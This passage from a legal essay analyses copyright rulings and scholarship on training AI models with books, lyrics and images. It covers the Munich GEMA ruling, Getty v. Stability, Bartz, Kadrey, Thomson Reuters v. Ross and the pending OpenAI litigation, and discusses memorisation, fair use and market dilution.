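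The Munich judges relied on the same kind of evidence as Cooper and colleagues. They noted that the probabilities of the tokens in the memorised lyrics were "often close to 100%", in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the court found two separate reproductions, one inside the model and one when ChatGPT showed the lyrics to a user. So OpenAI would have infringed even if no customer had ever asked for a song. The court also ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany.

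In *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, Jakub Wyczik argues that by treating an accident of training as copying, the court stretched the meaning of reproduction far beyond its purpose. The word "incidental" is fair, since OpenAI presumably didn't intend to store pop lyrics. But the law did not excuse Harrison, who hadn't intended to store "He's So Fine" either. Wyczik's objection has more force against the part of the ruling about the model alone, because nobody sued Harrison for merely remembering the song.

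In the English case, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. On 4 November, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the model was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. In a paragraph quoted by the European legal journal IRIS, she wrote that the model's weights store none of the works and are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

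The Getty ruling is much narrower. Popple and Acton (2026) point out that Getty never alleged that Stable Diffusion stored Getty's pictures, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence of memorisation. Getty argued instead that a model can be an infringing copy without containing copies of the pictures. The UK statute covers an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, and Getty said that nobody could have made Stable Diffusion without copying its photographs. The judge rejected this argument because an infringing copy must itself be a copy.

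| | GEMA v. OpenAI | Getty v. Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Well-known song lyrics | Photographs |
| Did the model store them? | Yes, the court found | No, both sides accepted |
| Were the weights a copy? | Yes | No |
| Did the ruling depend on the user's output? | No | No |

The rulings are compatible. A court could hold that weights are a copy only of the works they can reproduce, and GEMA and Stability would both have won under that rule. A novelist suing over a little-known book would usually lose, because the model would contain almost none of it.

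Neither ruling is final. OpenAI appealed, and its appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. By then the Munich court had largely ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay the composers damages, but the court has not set the amount, and that judgment is not final either.

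In England, the judge herself gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She explained in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025) that the point was a novel and important question of pure law on which reasonable lawyers might differ. Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

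If Getty wins, the result will be harder on AI companies than the Munich ruling, because a model could infringe without having memorised anything. Popple and Acton warn that Getty's argument might apply to any article made with the benefit of an infringing work at some stage. Applied to people, the same reasoning comes uncomfortably close to saying that a novel infringes because its author learned to write from pirated books. Popple and Acton also note that a company can get round such a ruling by keeping the weights on servers abroad and letting British customers use the model over the web.

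American judges have not yet ruled that a model's weights are a copy. Cooper and colleagues set out what could follow if one did. They conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, each of which could then be an infringing copy of *Harry Potter* and of every other copyrighted book from which the model has memorised more than a trivial amount of protected wording. US courts can award up to $150,000 per work and order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model. Fair use could still protect the developer, but more easily if it keeps the model on its own servers than if it gives the weights away. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones.

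### Filters and self-restraint

In the Bartz order, Judge Alsup avoided the question about weights by assuming that Anthropic's models had memorised the authors' books. He still found the training fair, because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Anthropic had put software between the model and its customers to prevent this, and he wrote that the authors would have a different case if it had failed. He compared the models to a person who memorises the modern classics and then writes something new in a blend of their styles.

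Matthew Sag defends a similar approach in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI. He argues that courts should judge how transformative a use is by what a model outputs under realistic conditions. The law treats people the same way. Under this approach, on Alsup's assumption, the filter separates a lawful model from an infringing one.

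A basic filter checks the model's output against a list of protected works and blocks a match before the customer sees it. Developers also train models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Liu and colleagues note that AI companies cite these measures in court.

Filters have already affected court cases. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty dropped its claim about Stable Diffusion's output after Stability blocked the prompts in question. The Munich court recognised that a company cannot easily remove a song from a trained model, but still made the company responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests filters as one measure. An adviser to the EU's highest court has since proposed that Google could be liable for infringing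 answers from its Gemini models, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

A filter is better than a person's restraint in one respect, because it does not depend on recognising what is being copied. Harrison could not hold back a tune he did not know he was remembering, and Keller could not check her story against one she had forgotten. Software can compare every sentence with a database. But that database may require the company to keep the books, or at least some digital fingerprint of them, which is one of the Authors Guild's complaints.

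A filter that looks for exact matches is worse at catching close imitation. A novelist with a good editor will notice that a chapter follows somebody else's scene by scene, even if no sentence is the same. Text can still infringe copyright when its wording differs widely from the original's. Software can look for close imitation too, but judging it is harder than finding 50 identical tokens.

The larger difference is that a person holds back by their own choice, while a filter is a separate program that belongs to the company. If someone knows a poem by heart and declines to write it out, nobody else can switch off that self-control. The company can loosen its filter, a determined user may get round it, and anyone who downloads an open model gets the weights without it.

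This may not matter to a court that looks only at output, as long as the filter works. But the comparison with a human reader is weaker if the reader is meant to be the model, because the model would produce the text if the filter didn't stop it. If the reader is meant to be the company, the filter is the company's own restraint, but the company also has to answer for the weights, which are a file it made and can copy, unlike anything in the aspiring novelist's head.

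## How US courts and scholars have treated the comparison with human learning

In *Bartz*, the authors themselves made the comparison with human learning. According to Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, they argued that using books to train Claude's models was like using them to train anyone to read and write, so authors should be able to stop Anthropic from doing it. The argument has some logic. Schools buy textbooks for their pupils, and publishers depend on those sales. If training is a kind of teaching, it is an ordinary use of a book, and authors expect payment for ordinary uses.

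Judge Alsup accepted the comparison with human learning and concluded that authors cannot exclude anyone "from using their works for training or learning as such". In the same passage, he wrote that it would be unthinkable to keep charging readers each time they use a book. He held that the training was transformative, "spectacularly so", and was fair use.

### From learning to copying

Alsup's reasoning can be set out in four steps.

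1. People who have obtained a book owe nothing more for learning from it.
2. Training a model on a book is a way of learning from it.
3. So authors have no right to control training as such.
4. Copies that training reasonably requires belong to the same use, so they are fair too.

The comparison with readers supports steps 1 to 3 at most. Step 4 introduces the copying that the authors sued over, and someone who learns from a paperback copies nothing. US law does not always allow people to copy in order to learn, as *Texaco* shows.

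Support for step 4 has to come from cases about copying as a means to another end, and Alsup discussed one of them when considering the pirated library. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade bought Sega's game cartridges and copied the code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use, and its reasoning didn't rely on any resemblance between Accolade's engineers and readers.

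The comparison also fits awkwardly with the word "transformative". Alsup compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer when he discussed the purpose of training, but when he discussed how much of each book Anthropic copied, he called training "as orthogonal as can be imagined to the ordinary use of a book". Reading is the ordinary use of a book, so the more closely training resembles reading, the less new its purpose is. Texaco lost partly because its scientists used their photocopies for the same purpose as the printed journal.

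The two descriptions are compatible if training resembles reading in its result, new text that doesn't copy anyone else's wording, but differs in method, because nobody reads the tokenised file for pleasure or information. Anthropic's case would then depend on the differences between a model and a reader as much as on the similarities.

### Whether computers may do what people do

The authors also argued that Anthropic wanted its models to absorb the creative parts of their books, not only facts and grammar. Alsup said this was the same argument and answered it with his example of the person who memorises the classics. He cited cases on what copyright does not protect. In *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), for instance, a playwright sued over a film that, like her play, was about a Jewish family and an Irish family joined by marriage. Judge Learned Hand ruled against her because the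 two works shared little more than a theme and some stock characters.

These cases show that a new work may take themes and techniques from an old one, but not that someone may copy the old work in full while learning from it. Nobody in *Nichols* complained about how the filmmakers had studied the play, so the case didn't address that question.

The authors' last argument was that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, even if everything Alsup said about people was true. They relied on a February 2025 ruling by Judge Stephanos Bibas against Ross Intelligence, a legal search company that had trained its software on a competitor's material. Alsup answered that Ross's software was not generative and that it found court opinions for lawyers, as the competitor's product did. He thought a better comparison would be a tool trained on briefs and articles to produce new legal writing,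 and wrote that another court had found fair use "on facts much like those" in *White v. West Publishing* (2014).

That is a generous reading of *White*. West Publishing and LexisNexis had copied lawyers' court briefs into databases that subscribers could search and read. Judge Jed Rakoff, who had ruled against MP3.com, found fair use because the publishers had turned documents written to win particular cases into a research tool. The decision is good support for copying with a new purpose, but it does not address machine learning, since no one had trained a model to write anything.

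Alsup never explained why a computer should have the same freedom as a person. He showed only that one precedent did not establish the opposite. That may be enough for a judge, since section 107 concerns the use and not who or what carries it out. But if so, Alsup's comparison with a human reader is only an illustration, and his holding has some other basis.

### Why copying whole books was reasonable

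Anthropic copied each book it chose in full, which normally counts against fair use under the third factor. Alsup followed the Google Books decision, in which the court looked mainly at how much of a work the copier made available to the public as a possible substitute. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude's users received any of their text.

Alsup said the authors had "a stronger point" in arguing that the copying was unnecessary, since Anthropic could have trained its models on other books, or on none. He accepted this but said the copying only had to be reasonably necessary. He reasoned that training takes billions of words, so even if books supplied a small share, Anthropic would have needed hundreds of thousands of them, and using any one was about as reasonable as using the next.

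A company that copies a million books can cite that number to justify the copying, but a student who copies a whole textbook has to justify copying that one book. The company has a stronger case on this factor because its model does not learn as a person does.

Alsup counted the nature of the works against Anthropic, because the company had chosen the books for their expression, and the effect on the market in its favour. Most of his reasoning on the first and third factors would stand without its references to human readers, because it relies on three other points: the copies served a purpose other than reading, the amount copied suited that purpose, and no infringing text reached the public. Judge Vince Chhabria, who ruled for Meta in *Kadrey* two days later, also found training highly transformative, but he objected to one of Alsup's comparisons with people.

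Barbara Bruni's *Training on Trial* finds a tension in both decisions. Courts used to expect that a transformative use would seldom replace the original. With generative AI, a company can use a novel for something quite unlike reading, and the resulting model may still compete with the novelist.

### The Copyright Office's objections

About six weeks before the Bartz order, the U.S. Copyright Office rejected the comparison with human learning in a report on generative AI training. Its objections concern both what the law allows people to do and how models differ from people.

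The Office pointed out that fair use does not excuse everything a person does in order to learn. A student could not copy all the books in a library for their own education, and would have to buy or borrow them. The Office saw no reason to be more lenient because a computer does the copying. This is the gap before step 4 again. The objection is strong because it does not depend on how models work. Even if training is learning, the Office's point that learning does not excuse copying still applies.

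The Copyright Office's example of a student who copies a library's books applies less well to the books Anthropic bought. A student who buys a textbook and scans it for private use has a much stronger claim to fair use. The example shows that learning does not excuse all copying, but it does not settle whether a buyer may make the further copies that training involves.

The Office also described differences between human learning and AI training that it considered legally important. People retain imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their own personalities and memories, whereas training starts from perfect copies, analyses them almost instantly and produces a model that writes at superhuman speed and scale. The Office drew on the law professor Robert Brauneis, who argues that copyright's list of exclusive rights rests on assumptions about human limits. On this view, the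 law can leave reading and remembering free because a person reads slowly, forgets most of the wording and writes only a few books, and the same freedom does not automatically extend to something without those limits.

Brauneis's explanation is plausible, though the statute gives no reason for leaving reading off the list. The contrast about memory is less convincing. Companies train on perfect copies, but Cooper and colleagues found almost nothing of most books in the finished models they tested and nearly all of a few, so "imperfect impressions" describes what a model retains of a typical book fairly well. The contrast in speed and scale is real, but it bears more on competition than on learning.

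The Office still thought that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative, and that courts would find some uses fair and others not. In its view, a company exceeds fair use if it uses vast numbers of works commercially to produce material that competes with them, especially if it obtained them illegally. The Office and Alsup therefore disagree far more about the comparison than about the first factor.

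The Copyright Office released the report on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and said that it expected no substantive changes. The next day the White House dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, who challenged the dismissal in court. No final version seems to have followed. Sixteen months later, the copyright scholar Matthew Sag still linked to the pre-publication text in a blog post discussed below. Whether or not it is final, the report does not bind courts on fair use, but judges may adopt its reasoning if they find it persuasive.

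### Non-expressive use

Since 2009, Sag has argued for a defence of training that does not depend on any similarity between a model and a human mind. In his brief to the New York court hearing the cases against OpenAI, he describes technical copying as fair use if it does not communicate an author's original expression to a new audience, unless it significantly harms the market. Such copying is usually called non-expressive use. He writes that Alsup and Chhabria "did not announce a new rule" and only applied one that courts had used for two decades.

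His precedents involve machines that do not read as people do. In 2009 an appeals court held that a plagiarism-checking company made fair use of student essays when it kept copies to compare with later ones. The company won although its software only compared strings of text and learned nothing about writing. In 2014 another appeals court approved HathiTrust, a digital collection built by university libraries, which let the public search for a word and see only the page numbers where it occurred. The Google Books decision followed a year later.

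The principle gives a fairly clear answer for the $6 novel. The scan, the cleaned file and the tokenised copies stay inside the company, so they are fair use unless the author proves serious market harm. If the chatbot gives a customer a chapter of the novel, that copy has no such protection. This answer does not depend on any similarity between models and brains.

Sag and Alsup both think training is transformative, but Sag disagrees with Alsup's view that the pirated library was a separate use. Sag would consider the source of the books under the market factor, as part of the overall judgment on training.

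#### Sobel's objection

Benjamin Sobel saw a problem with this defence in his 2017 paper *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, written before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. He argued that the older cases treated books as sources of facts, such as which words occur on which page, whereas some machine learning gets its value from how authors express themselves. He cited, among other examples, Google researchers who had trained software on thousands of novels to make its sentences sound more natural.

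The evidence in *Bartz* fits Sobel's description well, because Anthropic wanted "good writing" of a kind that "an editor would approve of". Calling that purpose non-expressive is odd in ordinary English.

In his brief, Sag dismisses "vague assertions" that models absorb expressive value. A fuller reply would be that a model can learn from a good sentence without keeping it. The sentence may be good because of its rhythm or the order in which it reveals things, and anyone may use those techniques. This reply answers Sobel if the rule is about what reaches a new audience. It is weaker if courts allow non-expressive uses because such uses cannot replace the original, since a model, unlike an index of page numbers, can write a novel.

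Sobel did not think a win for authors would solve the problem, because courts might impose damages large enough to stop useful research. A broad fair use ruling, on the other hand, would move value from writers to technology companies. Fair use had traditionally protected the public against powerful rights holders, but here the copier would often be the more powerful party.

#### Why machines may copy what people may not

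In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), James Grimmelmann argued that the case law treats machines better than people. In his account, courts had decided, almost by accident, that copying a work for a computer to process does not infringe, while copying it for people to read may.

Suppose the company prints 50 copies of its scanned novel and gives them to its staff so that they can learn to write better. That looks like *Texaco*, and the company would probably lose. If it uses the same text to train a model to write better, it has a good defence. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* complained that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, but in this example the law may let the company copy the novel to train a model and not to train its staff.

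Grimmelmann described this result and found it troubling. Copyright exists so that people will write for other people. A rule that makes machine processing free and human copying expensive gives companies a reason to have software read books in place of their employees, and makes human readers marginal in a system built for them.

### Arguments that start from learning

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made learning more central in *Fair Learning* (2021). They argued that companies should generally be free to train on copyrighted works when they want the parts that copyright doesn't protect. For example, a company that builds self-driving cars might copy a photograph of a street to teach its software to recognise stop signs, with no interest in the photographer's choice of light and angle.

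They also argued that licensing was impractical, because a training set can contain millions of works with thousands of owners and no company could find and pay them all. In their view, a duty to obtain licences would usually prevent the training and leave the owners with nothing. This argument was easier to defend in 2021 than it is now that publishers sell training licences, although Sag still thinks such deals cover only a small part of what developers need.

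Despite its name, fair learning depends on the company's purpose, not on whether a model learns as people do. Lemley and Casey thought the question became much harder if a developer trained a system to write songs in the style of one singer, such as Ariana Grande. Anthropic's purpose falls somewhere between recognising street signs and imitating a singer, because it wanted high-quality prose from many authors and did not set out to imitate any one of them. Wei and colleagues try to make this approach more exact by proposing to examine whether a training decision increased memorisation.

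Of the arguments in this section, Jessica Litman's defence of readers depends most on the comparison with human learning. In *The Exclusive Right to Read* (1994), she opposed the view that a text is reproduced whenever it appears in a computer's memory. If that were right, everyone who read on a screen would need permission, and copyright owners would gain a control over reading that they never had with paper books.

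An AI company can use part of Litman's argument to say that processing a book should not require permission merely because a machine has to copy the book to process it. But Litman objected to counting such copies because doing so threatened people's freedom to read.

| Argument | Does it need a likeness to people? | What follows for the company's copies of the $6 novel |
|---|---|---|
| Alsup on training | For the claim that authors cannot control learning, but not for the copies | Fair, as long as no infringing text reaches users |
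| Copyright Office | No, it rejects the likeness | Depends on the model's use, how the company got the book and the effect on sales |
| Sag on non-expressive use | No | Fair, unless the text reaches a new audience or the market harm is significant |
| Lemley and Casey on fair learning | No, it depends on what the company wants from the book | Fair if the company wants ideas and technique, doubtful if it wants this author's style |
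| Sobel's objection | No | Doubtful, because the company wants the novel for its prose |
| Grimmelmann on robotic readers | No, it depends on a contrast with people | Probably fair, though copies for the staff to read would not be |
| Litman on the freedom to read | Yes | Free only if the company or its model counts as a reader |

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the AI company on 29 September 2026, as Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reports. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, affirmed the Bibas ruling that the *Bartz* plaintiffs had cited.

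Ross Intelligence set out to build a legal search engine. A lawyer could type a question in plain language, and the software would return relevant passages from about ten million court opinions, which are free of copyright, without writing any text of its own. Its rival was Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters, whose editors write short statements of the points of law in each opinion, called headnotes.

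In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how Ross hired a contractor, LegalEase, to help teach its software which passages answer which questions. LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame their questions, and the "great" passages were most often those Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Judge Bibas compared 2,830 headnotes with the memos and the original opinions, and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them.

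Human memo writers did this copying by reading a headnote and turning it into a question in nearly the same words. The comparison with human learning would not have helped Ross even if it were perfect. Anyone may learn a point of law from a headnote and explain it, but they need a defence such as fair use to copy the editor's wording.

#### Purpose and market

The Third Circuit held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that Ross's use was not fair. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court considered that Ross wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes "for a highly similar purpose".

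There was unusually clear evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped that customers would switch, and some law firms did. Thomson Reuters had also used its headnotes to train its own AI search tool. Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross conceded that "at some level" the two products were the same to a user.

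Ross relied heavily on the same court's April decision about UpCodes, a website for builders that had republished copyrighted technical standards that were part of the law. The court thought this was probably fair use, even though the copying was word for word, because the site's purpose was to tell people what the law is. The owner of those standards had failed to prove that it lost business, as the law firm Sterne Kessler noted, but Thomson Reuters had better evidence.

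Bibas discussed purpose more fully in his ruling, which the Third Circuit affirmed. Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* explains that he found no "further purpose or different character" in Ross's use, because Ross had turned the headnotes into data for a competing research tool. He counted harm to both the market for legal research and a possible market for legal AI training data. He decided the other two factors in Ross's favour because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross never showed them to its users.

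In 2023, Bibas declined to decide the question without a jury. He thought the copying might be transformative if Ross's software had only studied patterns of language in the headnotes to find the right quotations. By 2025 he was focusing on the purpose of the finished product. Both descriptions of Ross's purpose are accurate, but much of the first fair use factor depends on which one a judge uses, because describing the training tends to make the copying look like a new use, while describing the product may make it look like competition.

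#### What it means for generative models

The Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, but copyright lawyers expect parties to test its reasoning almost immediately in the pending cases. That reasoning is clearly useful to rights holders. Madigan (2026), a lawyer at the Copyright Alliance, which represents them, warns generative AI defendants in the title of an article, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

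The parallel with a model trained on novels is imperfect. Ross's product did only what Westlaw did. Claude can write a thriller, but its customers also use it to correct emails and write software, so its overall purpose is much further from a novelist's than Ross's was from Westlaw's. A company that trained a model on romance novels and sold it only to generate romance novels would be much closer to Ross's position.

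Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did a disservice to fair use and misunderstood merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Headnotes illustrate the objection, because their editors generally follow the court's language and there may be only a few concise ways to state a holding accurately.

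Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had criticised Bibas's ruling on different grounds. He found it puzzling that Bibas called the use non-transformative while accepting that Ross's users saw court opinions, not headnotes. If non-expressive copying is fair, as Sag's theory holds, Ross had a strong case. The appeal decision is therefore hard to reconcile with that theory, unless his exception for significant market harm covers it. The exception would have to be broad, because Ross took customers from Westlaw without giving them any of Westlaw's text.

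### The OpenAI cases in New York

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is likely to give the next important ruling. The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025, about a dozen such cases were combined in Stein's court, and in September 2026 the parties asked him to decide the fair use question without a trial (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. He had not ruled by mid-November and does not seem to have ruled since.

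OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models "learn" from works and do not reproduce them. The publishers answer that the companies copied without a licence and built competing products. "Learn" suggests a comparison with people, but the companies' most prominent supporter makes little use of that comparison.

The US Department of Justice filed a statement on 1 September. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, quotes its central argument that OpenAI copies text so that a model can pick up statistical patterns, and that building "an intelligent, interactive model" is a different kind of purpose from informing or entertaining readers. The Department never uses the term "non-expressive use", but Sag recognises his own principle in its argument. The Department also wants courts to judge training separately from any infringing output.

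The rest of the statement is about policy. *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the statement warns "paid licensing" would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. That might be a reason for Congress to change the law, but it is not evidence that training resembles reading or leaves authors' markets unharmed. *Scoop* (Fischer and Flynn, 2026) reports that the filing surprised key government agencies. The filing also rejects the Copyright Office's theory of market harm, so Stein has conflicting advice from two parts of the same government and is free to ignore both.

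OpenAI has published excerpts from 20 supporting briefs. In one, the Computer and Communications Industry Association writes that companies analyse the works and do not copy them "to be consumed or distributed" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The selection includes Sag's brief, though it formally supports neither party, and omits all briefs supporting the publishers. The Authors Guild is suing OpenAI, while Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, supports the company.

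The Copyright Alliance (2026), which supports the plaintiffs, argues that training has no transformative purpose, and that a transformative purpose would not decide the case anyway. It also argues that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Bartz*, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* undermined many of the older precedents they cite. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The portrait looked different and perhaps meant something different, but the Court held that the first fair use factor favoured Goldsmith because Warhol's foundation had licensed it for the same purpose as her photograph, to illustrate a magazine article about Prince.

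*Warhol* helps the publishers more if Stein considers the purpose of a model's output than if he considers training by itself. A chatbot's summary of the news serves much the same purpose as a newspaper's, but newspapers don't sell articles mainly so that software can calculate probabilities from them. Alsup also cited *Warhol*, and thought that training passed its test.

In a brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers probably is not. People similarly let a journalist learn from a rival's reporting but object if the journalist reprints it.

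Stein also has a harder set of facts than Alsup did, because the Times alleges that ChatGPT reproduced its articles almost word for word.

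## Competing: whether scale makes a model unlike a reader who becomes a writer

Suppose a reader learns from the $6 novel, writes a better thriller and takes half the novel's sales. The first author has no claim, as long as the new book copies none of the first one's expression. The authors who sued Anthropic feared the same kind of loss on a much larger scale. They argued that a model trained on their books would produce a flood of competing books, even if none copied a sentence from theirs.

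Judge Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California assumed that training AI models on books would lead to an explosion of competing works, but did not count this as a harm. In his view, the authors who sued might as well complain that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same. He wrote that the Copyright Act aims to advance original works, not to protect authors against competition.

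Two days later his colleague Vince Chhabria ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit thirteen authors had brought over Meta's Llama models. In his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Chhabria called the schoolchildren comparison "inapt". He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. He thought Alsup had used a bad analogy to dismiss the most important of the four fair use factors, the effect on the market.

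Both judges expected many competing works, but they disagreed about what copyright is for. Chhabria thought that it exists above all to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. Alsup emphasised original works, which may not cover everything that gives the public more to read, because US courts have held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The schoolchildren will grow up to write original works in that sense. A thriller that a model writes from a one-line request probably isn't original in that sense, although a person who uses Claude to improve their own draft may well produce a work that is.

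Alsup and Chhabria also read *Sega v. Accolade*, a case about copying code to make compatible games, differently. Alsup cited it to show that competition is not a copyright harm. Chhabria replied that Accolade's games gained nothing from the creative parts of Sega's code, whereas a model writes better because it trained on authors' prose. His distinction works if learning from good prose means benefiting from its expression. If the model learns only pacing and technique, which nobody owns, its competition looks more like Accolade's. A novelist who reads widely also writes better because of other people's prose, but doesn't have to make copies of it to learn from it.

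### Market dilution

Chhabria described three ways training might harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the book, the author might lose licence fees, or the model might help people produce so many similar books that the original sells less (market dilution).

Dilution can happen in two ways. Someone who wants a spy novel may buy one written by a model instead of one by a human author. Or an online shop may list so many model-written spy novels that the customer never finds the human author's. Meta argued that a model's output should count only if it infringes copyright. Chhabria answered that sales lost to non-infringing books count too. He contrasted such books with a harsh review, which can also ruin sales but isn't a substitute for the book.

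He expected the effect to vary. Readers would still want Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, but might pass over lesser-known biographies. Memoirs seemed fairly safe because people read them for the author, while news articles and gardening guides seemed vulnerable. Machine-written mysteries would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales, but they might keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to keep writing. If the $6 paperback is a thriller by a little-known author, it is one of the books vulnerable to this competition.

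Courts had rarely needed to consider this kind of harm. A typical fair use case compares one original with one later work, which can displace only a limited number of sales, and a tool like Google Books only helps people find existing books. The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in its May 2025 report, but no court had based a decision on it.

The theory requires a difficult comparison, because Chhabria asked how authors would do if developers trained LLMs without copyrighted books, not how they would do if LLMs did not exist. Suppose the novel would sell 1,000 copies a year without LLMs, 800 with LLMs trained only on other material, and 700 with LLMs trained on everybody's books. The copying then accounts for 100 lost sales a year, not 300. Chhabria thought there would usually be a gap between the last two figures, because evidence in the case showed that training on books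 makes a model more creative and better at writing long texts, but he did not try to measure it.

A further problem for an author is that if the company had left out this one novel and used all the others, the model would be just as good and the novel would still sell 700 copies. The harm comes from copying many books together. The fourth factor partly allows for this, because courts also ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. But in his brief in the OpenAI litigation, Sag argues that individual rights are a poor fit for what he calls "speculative collective harms". He accepts that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances, so he leaves room for some claims based on output that doesn't infringe.

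Chhabria also used scale in Meta's favour. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that a model trains on a book much as a person reads one, so Meta's purpose was not new. Chhabria distinguished Meta's copying from that of a professor who copies a book for a student. A model learns by predicting missing words billions of times, and anyone can use the finished tool to create something, while the professor has taught one person. The size of Meta's audience therefore made its use more transformative under the first factor and more dangerous under the fourth. These effects are compatible because helping millions of people write may make it harder to earn a living from writing.

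### One reader and one company in numbers

A person who reads a book a week for 60 years gets through about 3,100 books:

52 books a year × 60 years = 3,120 books

Anthropic bought and scanned millions of books. Reading a round two million would take the same reader about 38,000 years, or 641 reading lifetimes. Anthropic did not train on all of its scans, but by Alsup's account even a model that learns mostly from other text needs hundreds of thousands of books. Reading 300,000 would take 96 lifetimes.

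This difference does little to support the authors' argument, because the payments grow in proportion to the number of books. At $6 a copy, the reader spends $18,720 over a lifetime and the company spends $12 million on two million books. A person who somehow read two million books would owe nothing extra for reading so many.

A model's output has no limit comparable to a human novelist's. Barbara Cartland, one of the most prolific novelists on record, published more than 700 books, and most novelists manage a few dozen at best. In 2025 researchers put the cost of generating 100,000 words of raw text at about $3, so the price of the used paperback would buy enough words for two novels, though the writing might not be good.

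The $6 the company paid for the novel also stays the same however many people use the model. With ten million users, it comes to less than a ten-thousandth of a cent each. A defender can fairly answer that each user also gets almost nothing from this novel, which is a tiny part of the training text. Still, if reading is free because one reader barely affects the market, that reason doesn't apply to the company.

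### Is it only a difference of degree?

People can also teach many others what they learn from one book. A teacher might buy the paperback once and show 30 students a year how the author hid the narrator's lie, reaching 900 students over 30 years. If one in 30 publishes a novel, that copy has helped to produce 30 competitors, and the author cannot ask the teacher for a share. Influential writers have an even greater effect. Tolkien's readers wrote many fantasy novels that compete with one another and with the authors who influenced Tolkien.

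On this view, a model does what teachers have always done, but faster. The reply shows that passing on a book's lessons many times over doesn't by itself create a debt, but not that the two kinds of competition are alike. Each of the 30 former students has to spend months or years on a novel, so the first author competes with people who have to do roughly the same amount of work. A publisher could get the same number of words from a model for about $90. Even after paying for editing, it could sell thrillers at prices too low for any human author to live on.

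Losing sales to a cheaper competitor is not by itself a copyright harm either. In the nineteenth century photographers took much of the portrait trade from painters of miniatures, who had no copyright claim because the photographers had not copied their pictures. The company did copy the novel, and under Chhabria's theory the lost sales matter only because they result from copying that would otherwise infringe.

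Whether the difference is one of degree or kind may matter less than it seems, because under the fourth fair use factor courts ask whether the harm to the market is substantial, which is itself a question of degree. Even if a model only does what a teacher does, ten thousand times as much, that harm could still be substantial.

### Why Meta won anyway

Chhabria ruled against the authors, although he expected authors to win many similar cases. They had relied mainly on Llama's ability to reproduce their text and on lost licence fees. Neither side's expert could get a model to output more than 50 tokens of a plaintiff's book, and Chhabria held that the lost fees did not count. The authors had not mentioned dilution in their complaint or their motion for judgment.

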